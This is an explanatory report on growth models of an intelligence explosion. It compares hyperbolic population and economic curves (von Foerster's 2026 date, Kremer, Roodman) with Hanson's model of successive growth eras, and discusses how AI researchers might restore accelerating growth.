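# Does the Number of Researchers Set the Date of an Intelligence Explosion, and How Far Can Accidents Move It?

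## The question and the growth models it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this argument assumes the process can repeat, with each system building a more capable successor.

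Scholars had already studied a similar, older loop. More people make more discoveries, discoveries let the world feed more people, and the larger population makes discoveries faster. Some growth models express this loop as an equation whose curve goes to infinity at a definite date. That date depends on the research population, meaning the number of human or artificial minds that produce new ideas.

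That is surprising, because history is full of plagues, burned libraries and inventions that could easily have come centuries earlier or later. The two questions are therefore what fixes the central date, if anything does, and how widely accidents spread the possible dates around it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, separate these questions in a model of AI research. They start with a smooth equation that yields a single date, then let discoveries arrive at random moments instead. The condition for an explosion stays the same, but the single date becomes a range. Even an observer who knows every parameter gains no relative precision as the explosion nears, because the range shrinks only in proportion to the time left. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

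### What the models put a date on

Writers use "intelligence explosion" for different events. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI systems that can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. This report uses Chan and colleagues' looser sense, which doesn't require anything to reach infinity.

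The stricter definition describes a mathematical singularity. Ord uses the word in a purely mathematical sense. A model has a singularity if its curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that the curve rises past every finite value as it approaches a particular moment. A third event is an economic takeoff, a large and lasting rise in the growth rate of output, as in the Industrial Revolution.

Any of these can happen without the others. AI research could speed up tenfold and then level off, which would be an intelligence explosion with no singularity. Chan and colleagues point out that experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time, so the economy could also keep growing at about its old rate for a while after the speedup.

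The distinction matters because the best-known dates belong to the second and third events. In a 1960 paper, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population and arrived at 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extrapolated gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Neither equation has a term for AI, so reading a date from either one as the date of an intelligence explosion requires the added assumption that AI is what would make growth speed up again. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible means, but that is his judgement about the present century, not a result of his equation.

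### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals. A population of 100 million that doubles every 1,000 years reaches 200 million after 1,000 years and 400 million after 2,000. It grows forever but is finite at every date.

Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay on the end of runaway population growth, changes one thing in this picture by making each doubling take half as long as the one before. The population starts at 100 million in the year 1 and reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million around 1500, 800 million around 1750 and 1.6 billion around 1875. The intervals of 1,000, 500, 250, 125 years and so on add up to 2,000 years, so the population doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite by about the year 2000. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

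The general equation is short. If y is the size of the population or the economy,

growth rate = s · y^B

where s is a constant and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as the quantity gets larger. Any positive B, however small, gives a blow-up date, the date at which the curve reaches infinity. In the example B is 1, because each doubling of the population doubles the growth rate.

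To find the blow-up date, it helps to follow y^(−B) instead of y. When B is positive, this quantity shrinks as y grows, and it reaches zero when y reaches infinity. It also shrinks at a constant speed. The equation says that y increases by s · y^(1+B) per year, and by the chain rule y^(−B) then falls by exactly sB per year, whatever the size of y. A quantity that starts at y^(−B) and loses sB every year runs out after

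remaining time = y^(−B) / (sB)

years. Since s · y^B is the current growth rate, the same formula reads

remaining time = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

One can check this against the example. In the year 1 the population is growing at 0.05% a year, and with B equal to 1 the remaining time is 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years. (The rate is a little below what a steady 1,000-year doubling would need, because growth speeds up within each doubling too.)

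For something growing at 2% a year, the remaining time is 50 years if B is 1 and about 91 years if B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP. This four-decade difference comes entirely from the estimate of how strongly size has affected growth, without any accident. The current growth rate has a similar effect. If B is 0.55 and growth is 1.5% instead of 2%, the remaining time is about 121 years. Any blow-up date therefore depends on two measured numbers, and some of the disagreement about dates is disagreement about those numbers.

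Nobody takes the infinity literally. In the example, the seventh doubling would begin around 1970 and take less than 16 years, but Slate Star Codex notes that even with unlimited food a population could at most double each generation. A blow-up date is best read as a deadline by which either the model must fail or the world must change beyond recognition. Ord defends using such models on these terms. Exponential curves also fail eventually, when food or space runs out, but people still use them for the period when they fit. A hyperbolic curve can be useful in the same way, although that period may end sooner.

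### Why more people should mean faster growth

An equation can fit past growth without explaining why size should speed growth up. Economists' explanation is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it whole for everyone else, whereas a field or a drill bit serves one user at a time. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, Roodman (2020) quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle, which lights another without losing its own flame. A better plough invented in one village can therefore raise harvests in every village, and more villages have more people to invent the next one.

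Roodman shows the effect with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation it invests enough to double everything. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, which alone would double output. Technology has also doubled, and both copies can use all of it, so output quadruples. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest, which triples each input from two units to six and raises output ninefold, to 36. If technology had stood still, output would have only doubled each generation.

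The population version of the loop also requires new ideas to increase the population. They do this by raising the Malthusian limit, which is the population that a given technology can feed and the level to which numbers return after a gain or a loss. Slate Star Codex describes an island with enough coconuts for 100 people. If more are born, some starve, and the population falls back to 100. If the islanders learn to farm the trees better, the limit might rise to 200, and if they learn to fish, to thousands. The islanders get no richer, because each improvement goes to feeding more people. But more people also come up with more ideas, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

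The limit also matters for accidents. By the remaining-time formula alone, a plague that killed half the population would double the wait when B is 1. But if the survivors keep their technology, the limit stays the same, and their descendants can refill the island. If the islanders forgot how to fish, the population could not recover in this way until someone rediscovered fishing.

The demographic transition broke the link from ideas to people. Birth rates fell as richer families began to have fewer children than they could feed, so greater wealth no longer led to population growth. Without that link, what happens to growth depends on how knowledge accumulates.

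### The idea production function

Growth economists describe that accumulation with an idea production function, a formula for how fast knowledge grows given the number of researchers and the knowledge already held. The version that most of this literature uses comes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge per year. A is the stock of knowledge, L is the research population, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

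The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%, because some researchers work on the same problems. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of making new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did in biology. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder, because researchers made the easier discoveries first. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel.

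If φ is 0.5, existing knowledge helps researchers find more, so a fixed number of them will add more each year in absolute terms. But the stock of knowledge grows by a larger percentage than their annual additions do, so its percentage growth rate still falls. With a fixed number of researchers, that rate stays constant only if φ is exactly 1. Papers that say ideas are "getting harder to find" usually mean only that φ is below 1. Many of them, including Ord's, write the exponent as 1 − β, where β measures that difficulty.

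The formula also treats L as a head count, with every researcher equally good. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model, taken literally, implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, and it is a reason to be cautious about converting computing power into a number of "researchers".

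### When the models blow up

The formula's predictions depend mostly on how L changes over time. With a fixed research population and φ below 1, knowledge keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate, so it neither blows up nor sustains exponential growth.

If the research population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/(1 − φ), in the notation used here (*Explosive growth from AI automation*, 2023). With 1% population growth, λ of 1 and φ of 0.5, knowledge grows by 2% a year. Human biology therefore caps economic growth, because it limits how fast people can reproduce. Population growth also drives long-run growth in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), whose model adds capital.

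This is the leading explanation for the steady growth of rich countries, but it doesn't easily fit the American record. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a remarkably even pace. Slate Star Codex mentions a possible explanation, that a rising share of the population went into research, so L grew faster than the population did. However, that share cannot rise forever.

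A blow-up needs L to respond to A. Take the simplest Malthusian case, in which the population, and the number of discoverers with it, rises in proportion to technology. Putting A in place of L turns the formula into the hyperbolic equation, with

B = λ + φ − 1.

Knowledge explodes if λ + φ is greater than 1, grows exponentially if the sum is exactly 1, and its growth slows if the sum is less than 1. With λ of 1 and φ of 0.5, the scale effect is 0.5, and at 2% growth the remaining time is 100 years. Knowledge can still go to infinity when ideas get harder to find, provided the research population grows fast enough to compensate.

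The old population model's algebra also applies to AI. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, L is again proportional to A, even without human population growth. Chan and colleagues write the condition as r > 1, where r is λ/(1 − φ), which is the same inequality rearranged. The condition is easier to meet if an economy can also buy research capacity with its output. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) models an economy in which capital does the research and output is reinvested. The condition is then r + α > 1, where α measures how much capital contributes to output. If α were 0.4, an r above 0.6 would be enough.

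Ord thinks these conditions make a true singularity look too easy. They assume that improvements feed back continuously, but each round of a real feedback loop takes time, because a child has to grow up or an AI developer has to train the next model. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth would then have no asymptote, so a blow-up date would have no exact meaning, though growth may still outrun every exponential.

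Roodman, by contrast, argues that steady growth is the harder result to get from a model. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth because Solow set the growth rates of technology and labour outside the model. When Roodman let every input depend on output, steady growth almost disappeared from the possible outcomes, and the simulated economy tended to explode or decay. He ran the model twice, starting with many people but little technology, capital or skill. When the scarce inputs started at 0.03117, the economy exploded around 1800. When they started at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it never escaped poverty.

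## The view that population sets the date

If more people make more discoveries, and discoveries support more people, then a forecaster might need to know little besides the number of people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) tried to forecast on that basis in *Doomsday*. They began with the opposite case, in which growth slows as numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a fixed supply of food, so each extra fly leaves less for the others, and the population eventually stops growing.

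Von Foerster and colleagues thought people differ from flies because people can communicate. Flies in effect play a game against one another in which one fly's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and a large, well-connected coalition resembles a single player whose only opponent is nature. An extra person then helps the rest, so the population's growth rate should rise with its size. The paper didn't single out invention as the reason, an argument that came later.

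They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1/k. They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here t is the calendar year and the exponent is k, so B is about 1.01. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. It goes to infinity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The exact day, Friday, November 13, was a joke. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

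According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The researchers did not expect famine, because technology had kept pace with population growth for a hundred generations, but they wrote that their great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

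### How the forecast did

The day has now passed, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The table compares the equation's mid-year values with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the last one comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
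|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.06 |

World population stayed ahead of the equation's predictions for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited by UA.News, says the equation did better in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, and that population began to lag behind it around 1993. But the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date.

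But the growth rate had stopped rising a generation before 1990. The equation requires average growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, actual growth was 2.0% in the 1960s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Slate Star Codex puts the departure from the curve in 1961, which is about right for the growth rate but three decades too early for the total. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have concluded that the model was doing well.

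The margin of 5.5 years also understated the uncertainty. It measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation continued to hold, and the equation later stopped holding.

The failure refutes the claim that a larger population always grows faster. It is weaker evidence about whether more people produce more ideas, because the 1960 equation contains only population. The acceleration depends on two links, from people to technology and from technology back to people, and would end if either broke. Finding out which one broke requires a model that contains both.

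### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer published such a model in 1993. It needs three assumptions.

The first concerns output. If A is the level of technology and p is the population, then with a fixed amount of land

output = A · p^α

where α is less than 1. Extra workers add less and less because they share the same fields. Dividing by p gives income per person, A · p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls with crowding.

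The second assumption is Malthusian: population settles at the size that brings income per person back to a fixed level. Solving for this size gives

p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

The exponent depends on 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. Kremer takes one third as a generous estimate, which makes population proportional to the cube of technology. If technology doubles, the world can support eight times as many people. With the old technology, eight times the workers on the same land would produce four times as much (8 to the power of 2/3). Doubling the technology raises that to eight times as much, so output per person is the same as before.

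The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, no matter how many other people there are. Because inventions are nonrival, the growth rate of technology is then g · p, where g measures inventiveness per person.

The result follows in one step. Because population is proportional to technology raised to the power 1/(1−α), its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times technology's growth rate. Therefore

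growth rate of population = g · p / (1−α).

Growth is proportional to size, so B is 1, and the curve blows up. The fitted curve of 1960 now has an economic explanation.

The third assumption looks too strong, since researchers duplicate each other's work and may run out of easy discoveries. Kremer therefore also works through the general idea production function. In terms of its exponents λ and φ, the scale effect becomes

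B = λ − (1−α)(1−φ).

With λ of 1 and land's share at one third, B is still 2/3 when φ is 0. It stays positive unless φ falls as low as −2, which would mean that ideas become harder to find very quickly. If population rose only in proportion to technology, φ of 0 would give just exponential growth. The Malthusian world was much more explosive because a small improvement in technology supported a large increase in people. I think the best theoretical argument for the population view is that it holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about research.

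### A million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that begin in 1,000,000 BC, with about 125,000 early humans. The population reaches 4 million by 10,000 BC, 170 million by the year 1, 425 million by 1500 and 5.3 billion by 1990. Annual growth rises from under 0.001% before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and the year 1, and to 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

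He divided this history into 37 periods and regressed the growth rate in each on the population at its start. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would be zero. It was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave long periods more weight than short ones, the slope barely changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Three other historians' population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

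At the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, the weighted slope implies growth of about 1.5% a year and a remaining time of 66 years, which again gives 2026. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both fits depend heavily on the same few centuries of modern growth.

The early population figures are rough estimates, since there were no censuses in 10,000 BC. Kremer argues that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population in one period, a small population appears to grow quickly by the next. The greater difficulty is that population isn't the only thing that accelerated. Knowledge may have grown faster because there was more of it to build on, with the number of people making no difference. A model with φ of about 4 and no role for population would produce the same curve.

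Kremer rejects this alternative based on modern evidence. If φ were 4, each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold. He adds that among regions cut off from one another until about 1500, the larger ones had more advanced technology.

Kremer's million years of data are less decisive about the exact value of B. When he estimated it by regression, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. At 2% growth, a B of 0.91 gives a remaining time of 55 years, and a B of 1.43 gives 35.

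### What a doubling is worth

If population sets the date, a larger population should bring it forward by a calculable amount. The remaining time is proportional to y^(−B), so doubling y multiplies it by 2^(−B). This halves the remaining time when B is 1, and cuts it by about 32% when B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP.

On the 1960 curve, the blow-up was about 67 years away in 1960. Twice as many people would have cut that to 33 years and moved the date to about 1993. In the year 1000, with 1,027 years to go, doubling the population would have moved the date to about 1513, or to about 1700 if B were 0.55.

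The effect shrinks over time because each doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes less time than the last. Current size determines all later growth, so a sudden doubling skips the years that the next doubling would have taken. That was five centuries in the year 1000 and about 33 years by 1960.

This calculation assumes that the population stays doubled. In a Malthusian world, that can happen only if the Malthusian limit doubles too. If population is proportional to the cube of technology, a 26% improvement in technology is enough, since 1.26 cubed is about 2. So a lasting 26% gain in technology would move the date as far as a lasting doubling of the population.

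A temporarily larger population might still invent something before it shrank. Kremer considers the objection that crowding makes people poorer and gives them less opportunity to invent, so it could reduce the total number of inventions. If land's share of output is one third, this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of their income.

### One curve or several

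All of this treats s, the constant that links size to growth, as fixed throughout history. Yakovenko's study casts doubt on that, because no single hyperbola fits its population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential, and the population took nearly 3,000 years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently, along a curve that would reach infinity in the year 3130. The population began to follow a hyperbola like the one from 1960, with a blow-up date of 2030, only in about 1700.

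The two later curves cross in 1693. At that point, about 1,440 years remained on the old curve and about 340 on the new one. The switch cut the remaining time by three quarters with no change in population. When B is 1, the population would have to double twice to have the same effect. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, a well-informed adviser to Elizabeth I would have been wrong about the date by about 1,100 years rather than 110.

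That conclusion depends on how one treats the years just before the switch. Kremer's table shows population flat or falling during the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the early seventeenth century, so these disasters may have made the older curve too flat. His tests find no break at 1800 in the full data, but they do find one if the data stop in 1960. He suggests that inventiveness per person may have risen, or that a cluster of related inventions made one another easier. In either case, the date would depend on something besides population.

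Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, take the opposite approach and fit one equation to 12,000 years:

growth rate = e^(Ky) / τ

where y is the population, τ is a time constant, and K determines whether size speeds growth up or slows it down. If Ky is small, e^(Ky) is close to 1 + Ky, and the second term gives the hyperbolic growth of the 1960 paper. A positive K produces a blow-up and a negative K a slowdown.

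The equation needs a different value of K for each period. K is 0.062 from the Industrial Revolution to the Second World War, 0.072 from 1929 to 1978 and −0.032 from 1970 onwards. The equation can describe the turn around 1970, but only with a new value of K. Zaccone and Trachenko's only suggestion about the cause is that rising education may have helped.

They also ask what would happen if the earlier, accelerating pattern returned. Their preprint gives a blow-up as early as 2053. The study appeared in *Chaos, Solitons & Fractals* in May 2026, and Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests* reports that the runaway date is now around 2078. The headline refers to a different scenario, in which the number of people the Earth can support suddenly falls to 2 billion. Zaccone calls this an illustration, not a forecast.

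### Why growth left the curve

Kremer's fuller model explains the turn without changing any constants. In the simple version, population adjusts to new technology at once, but real families take time to have children and can have only so many. While technology improved slowly, this hardly mattered, because population caught up and income fell back to its old level.

As the population grew, however, technology improved faster. Population had to grow faster to catch up and fell a little further behind each time, so income per person rose slowly. Kremer then draws on studies of fertility, which find that higher income means more surviving children among poor people but fewer beyond a certain income, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. Once income passes that point, population growth falls, which raises income per person further.

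In this model, hyperbolic growth therefore ends even without a plague, a famine or a government policy. The acceleration makes people rich, and rich people have smaller families, so the population never reaches infinity.

Some ecologists read the same turning point differently. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) describes an analysis by Corey Bradshaw, Paul Ehrlich and others of two centuries of records, in which the population grew faster as it got larger until the 1950s. In a reply to a critic, Bradshaw (2026) defends treating the later decline in the growth rate as evidence that humanity has exceeded what the planet can sustain. He also argues that the demographic transition is mainly a description, and that nothing in the theory requires growth to slow.

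He has a point about the theory in its bare form, but Kremer's version supplies a mechanism and fits the circumstances better. If shortages had been holding the population down, as they do with flies in a bottle, we would expect lower incomes and more deaths. Instead incomes rose, and UA.News notes that life expectancy increased and child mortality fell sharply. Environmental damage could still impose limits later. The two accounts agree about the blow-up date, since in both, more people no longer means faster population growth.

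The world has more or less followed the advice given in 1960. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Population is still growing because people live longer and past growth left many young adults. The United Nations projects that it will peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

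Yakovenko expects a much earlier peak, of 8.23 billion in 2030, and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is this steep because his formula is symmetrical, so population falls as quickly as it rose. He chose the formula because it doesn't go to infinity and it fits the data so far. Those data contain no decline, so they can't show whether the second half of the curve is right.

### Turning money into researchers

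Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, applies this history to economic growth. He argues that for most of history societies could dependably turn wealth into researchers, because wealth fed more people, but that the demographic transition ended this. Wealth now goes into machines and higher incomes, he says, and "tractors can't invent things". He credits most of these ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

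On this view, the economy stopped accelerating around 1960 because population did. Sending a larger share of people to university can make up for this only for a while.

AI could again let a richer world have more researchers, because money can buy computers to run AI systems that do research. The world wouldn't have to wait for people to be born and grow up. This would work even if the systems were no cleverer than people, as long as their number rose with spending.

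In a reply to a reader, Alexander distinguishes this from AI as a research tool. A tool that doubles a scientist's output speeds up research once, and giving the scientist a second one needn't triple the original output. Hyperbolic growth returns only if more spending keeps producing more research, which requires AI to replace the scarce human part of the work. If an AI system still needed a person to choose each experiment, the number of people would still limit research.

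Restoring the loop would not bring back the old date, because the growth rate and the scale effect could both differ from their 1960 values. If AI systems multiplied much faster than people ever did, the remaining time could be far shorter than in a loop that depends on births. The population record can support the claim that such a loop accelerates, but estimating the new loop's speed requires evidence about AI.

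World population has grown 2.7-fold since 1960, from 3.02 to 8.06 billion. In Kremer's simplest model, technology should therefore be improving 2.7 times as fast now, but it is not. Charles Jones had already objected that productivity growth was steady or falling after the war even though population kept growing, and he concluded that φ is below 1. Kremer accepts that his model can accommodate this, and shows that φ of 0.4 and λ of 1.2 would match both the ancient acceleration and steady modern growth. The record since 1960 is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the link from people to ideas, but is consistent with a weaker version.

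### Counting "science-producing power"

Another proposal tries to keep the original curve by changing what it counts. It starts from two equations, where N is the number of people and S is the stock of science:

dN/dt = C1·N·S

dS/dt = C2·S·N

In the first equation, science makes the population grow faster, and in the second, people make science grow faster. Both right-hand sides contain the same product, so N and S rise in a fixed proportion to each other. Once both are far above their starting values, S is approximately (C2/C1)·N. Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = C2·N², which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Yakovenko derives his accelerating curves from two equations of the same form.

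The proposal is to read N as "science-producing power" instead of people. Until the middle of the twentieth century the two were the same, because only people did science. Computers arrived at about the time population departed from its hyperbolic curve. On this reading, N may have continued to follow the hyperbola, with part of it now in machines, which a census doesn't count.

Testing the idea requires a measure that counts people and computers together. This could be total computing power with some allowance for human brains, the hours that people and machines spend on science, or the number of papers and lines of code. If someone tries them all and keeps whichever gives a hyperbola, the fit is little evidence for the idea. The same is true of a single measure if the number of people that a computer counts as can change, because someone could choose a number for each decade that puts the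 total back on the curve.

A fair test would fix the measure first and then look at the second equation. Dividing it by S gives

growth rate of science = C2·N.

On this view, doubling the science-producing power doubles the percentage growth rate of science. The human part of that power has grown 2.7-fold since 1960, and counting computers at any positive weight can only raise the total. The growth rate of science should therefore have risen at least 2.7-fold. If productivity is a reasonable measure of science, it has not risen that much.

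A defender could measure science by something other than productivity, such as published papers, but would then have to explain why faster growth in papers hasn't made the economy grow faster. A defender could also allow for ideas getting harder to find by replacing S on the right-hand side of the second equation with S^φ and setting φ below 1. That fits the period since 1960 much better, but it also turns the proposal back into Jones's idea production function, in which a blow-up is no longer guaranteed.

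## The view that growth moves in eras

The population view applies one equation to the whole of history. On the rival view, growth depends mainly on how people make their living. Hunting, farming and industry each have a typical growth rate, and adding people within one of these eras does little to change that rate. A forecaster would then need to know when the next era will begin, and the number of people might do little to help predict that.

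### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson turned this idea into a formal model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to world output over two million years, and in 2000 he revised the results using 54 estimates. His first curve is a sum of exponentials:

output = c₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term stands for one way of growing. D is its doubling time, t is the date, and c sets its size at the starting date. The fastest-growing term eventually outgrows the rest, however small it is at first. If industry starts at 1% of output and doubles every 15 years while everything else hardly grows, it makes up half of output after about a century. Soon after that, the whole economy grows nearly as fast as industry.

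The best fit had four terms, with doubling times of 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a period starting around 1730 and 15 for industry. Hanson couldn't say what the 58-year term stood for. It seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried another way of combining an old part of the economy, x, with a new part, y:

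output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula reduces to the plain sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and a value near zero makes it slow. With this formula he needed only three eras.

| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Growth in output during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
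| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 590-fold so far |

The estimated value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the much slower switch to industry. Hanson suggests that hunters and farmers competed for land and labour, so one way of life displaced the other. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming technology.

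The era model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But the era model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so we should expect it to fit more closely. Christiano made this objection in the forum debate on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He had simulated growth that accelerated continuously but with random ups and downs. Two unrelated exponentials spliced together often fitted a single run well, so a good fit can suggest eras where none exist.

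Roodman instead objects that every term in a sum of exponentials is present from the beginning, which implies that industry already existed two million years ago in a minuscule amount and took that long to become noticeable. He knows of no simple theory in which the present state of the economy produces one era after another.

### When the next era would begin

Hanson forecast the next era by treating past transitions as representative of future ones. The switch to farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold, and the switch to industry about 140-fold. He got a third ratio, about 150, by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier era. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

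The date is much less certain. If industry multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also counted how many times the leading part of the economy doubles during its own era, which gave 2067 and 2075. The comparison with brains gave 2072 by the first method and 2120 by the second.

He then refitted the model using only the data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry took over moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

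Even the predicted speed changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, he was writing of a doubling time of days, though he said the evidence only weakly suggested this. Three ratios are a very small sample, and one of them compares brains with economic output.

World growth since then has also been slower than the three-era version predicted. Its parameters implied growth above 5% a year by 2020, but actual growth has been closer to 3%. Christiano notes that the slowdown of recent decades is unexpected under both Hanson's model and the hyperbolic one.

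### A staircase and a ramp

Roodman points out that ever-faster eras also lead to a singularity. Suppose each era lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. An era that doubles output every two weeks lasts 18 weeks. The next doubles it about every two hours and ends within a day, and the one after that lasts eight minutes. The total stays under 19 weeks no matter how many eras follow. Hanson doesn't expect an endless series, because he thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades.

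The two views are also closer on the distant past than they look. The growth rate rises in jumps in Hanson's account and smoothly in Kremer's, but the average slope is nearly the same. In Hanson's table, output grew about 480-fold during the hunting era, and the growth rate then rose about 250-fold. The hyperbolic equation gives the same result with a scale effect B of about 0.9. The farming era and the switch to industry give a similar value of B.

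The two views differ more on how an extra person affects growth. On the ramp, a larger population speeds up growth at once, while on a step it doesn't change the growth rate but might bring the next step closer. Hanson considers this possibility when he asks why earlier economies didn't grow faster. A new way of growing might need an economy of some minimum size, or a larger economy might have more chances to discover it.

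If the next era starts when the economy reaches a fixed size, a sudden doubling of the economy would bring that era forward by one doubling time, which was about 900 years in the farming era and about 15 years when Hanson wrote. Size would still set the date, but growth rates within an era would not show this, because they would stay constant until the economy reached that size.

### Was growth speeding up before industry?

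Garfinkel, a researcher on long-run risks, asked whether the ramp existed before the Industrial Revolution. He tested the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. His alternative was a single change in how growth worked, around the time of industrialisation. Both accounts predict the modern speedup, so he used earlier data to choose between them.

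When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1 but includes 0, the value for exponential growth. He also found that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may stop Kremer's growth model from predicting hyperbolic growth.

Roodman replied that rejecting a B of 1 doesn't settle the more important question of whether B is above zero, since any B above zero gives a blow-up date. Garfinkel's interval includes zero, but it also includes a B of 0.1, which at 2% growth would put the date 500 years away. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, and said he didn't put much weight on the regression anyway because the early data were too poor.

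Christiano objected to setting the later data aside. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings, a period's weight as evidence depends on how many doublings it contains. By Kremer's figures, population doubled more than three and a half times between 1500 and 1990, and fewer than seven times in the 11,500 years before that. The modern data are also the most reliable, and they show a gradual acceleration that doesn't fit well with a switch between two exponentials. Garfinkel answered that a change of era could take a few centuries and follow no neat curve. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave population a large boost at that time.

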